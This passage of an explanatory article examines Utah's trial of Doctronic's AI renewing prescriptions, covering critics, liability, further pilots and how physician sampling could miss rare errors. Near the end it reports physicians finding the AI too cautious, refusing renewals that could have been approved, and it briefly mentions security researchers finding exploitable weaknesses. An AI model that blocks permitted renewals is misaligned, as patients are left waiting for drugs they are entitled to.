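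Disagreement does not prove danger either, because a cautious physician may request a test that turns out normal. In an early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". No one had reported a serious safety incident in roughly three months. But kidney damage can take longer than that to appear, and the patient and her doctor might not connect it with the renewal.

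A stronger test would follow patients' laboratory results and hospital admissions, and compare them with those of similar patients who renewed the usual way.

### The critics, and the replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That reason is good for phase 1, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

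Pharmacists have objected that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril (Drug Topics, 2026). Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that he worries about patients who mention a headache or a rash, because a clinician would consider whether the drug had caused it (*Paging Dr. Algorithm*). Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor" and said that it checks more things than most doctors do at an appointment (Becker's Hospital Review). It may well check more, but the trial has produced no evidence that it is safer.

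The state's best argument is that patients are also harmed when they cannot get their drugs. Its memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including cost. So some patients would probably benefit from a quick renewal, but the trial has not yet shown how many, or whether the benefit outweighs the harm from wrong renewals.

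Outside security researchers also found weaknesses that could be exploited through deliberate misuse. The state replied that its guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. This is reassuring about opioids, but less so about someone who lies to get another drug on the list, which could be dangerous even if it is not addictive.

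### If the patient sues

Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. In later slides, the state listed updated terms among the trial's improvements.

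Becker's reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

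To bring a claim, the lisinopril patient would want to know what the AI asked her and what it found in Surescripts. Doctronic must log every decision point and make the log available for review. But the agreement exempts the AI from a state rule requiring telehealth providers to give patients their medical records. Federal privacy law may still entitle her to those records. The sub-postmasters' experience with Horizon is a good reason to give her the log automatically.

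### More waivers, in Utah and elsewhere

Utah has approved several more trials, including one in which Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three others that the state announced in October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draft pelvic physiotherapy plans. Nolla Health's AI goes further than Doctronic's by issuing new prescriptions, though only for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians will review prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they are issued and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

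The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written permission to reduce human oversight. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will also take part.

Doctronic has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have waiver programmes similar to Utah's, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), but no state other than Utah appeared to have approved AI renewals by December 2026.

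Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in October, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. HealthDay reported in November that Utah had continued the trial and dropped two drugs from the list. There was no clear public sign that the trial had moved to phase 2.

### Whether the trial would catch a rare error

A waiver lets a state learn how an AI works with real patients, which simulations cannot fully show. The state can also limit which drugs the AI can renew and stop the trial if something goes wrong. But the patients choose to take part, so they may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than other patients. The trial is also small, so it could miss rare errors.

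Suppose the AI wrongly approves one renewal in 1,000, for no reason anyone can find. If each patient renews one drug, there is a 22 per cent chance of at least one such error in phase 1, and a 71 per cent chance across the first two phases. In phase 3, if the AI approved 10,000 renewals a month, about ten would be wrong. A 10 per cent sample would include at least one of those errors in about 65 per cent of months. If the physicians reviewing the sample missed two-thirds of the errors, as physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment with drafted messages, they would find at least one in about 29 per cent of months.

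Finding an error would still help, because Doctronic could rerun the case and search for other patients who had given similar answers. The trial would be much worse at finding errors that leave nothing unusual in the log. A physician who reviews the lisinopril case sees the same incomplete information as the AI, so the mistake might be missed even if physicians reviewed every case.

The state could look for these errors by comparing renewals with hospital records and later blood tests, at least for patients who consent. It could also submit requests from invented patients, include some that should be refused for a hidden reason, and count how many of those the AI approves. This would test rare combinations of drugs and illnesses without putting anyone at risk.

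Doctronic plans to update the system regularly, and the agreement does not require it to repeat the earlier phases after each update. Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that physicians thought it was too cautious about. This would help patients who had to wait unnecessarily, but the system could also approve requests from some who needed a physician. Mello has warned of such "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first. The state could require Doctronic to rerun its past cases on each new version, as the bank could with its address changes, and have physicians review every request that only the new version would approve.
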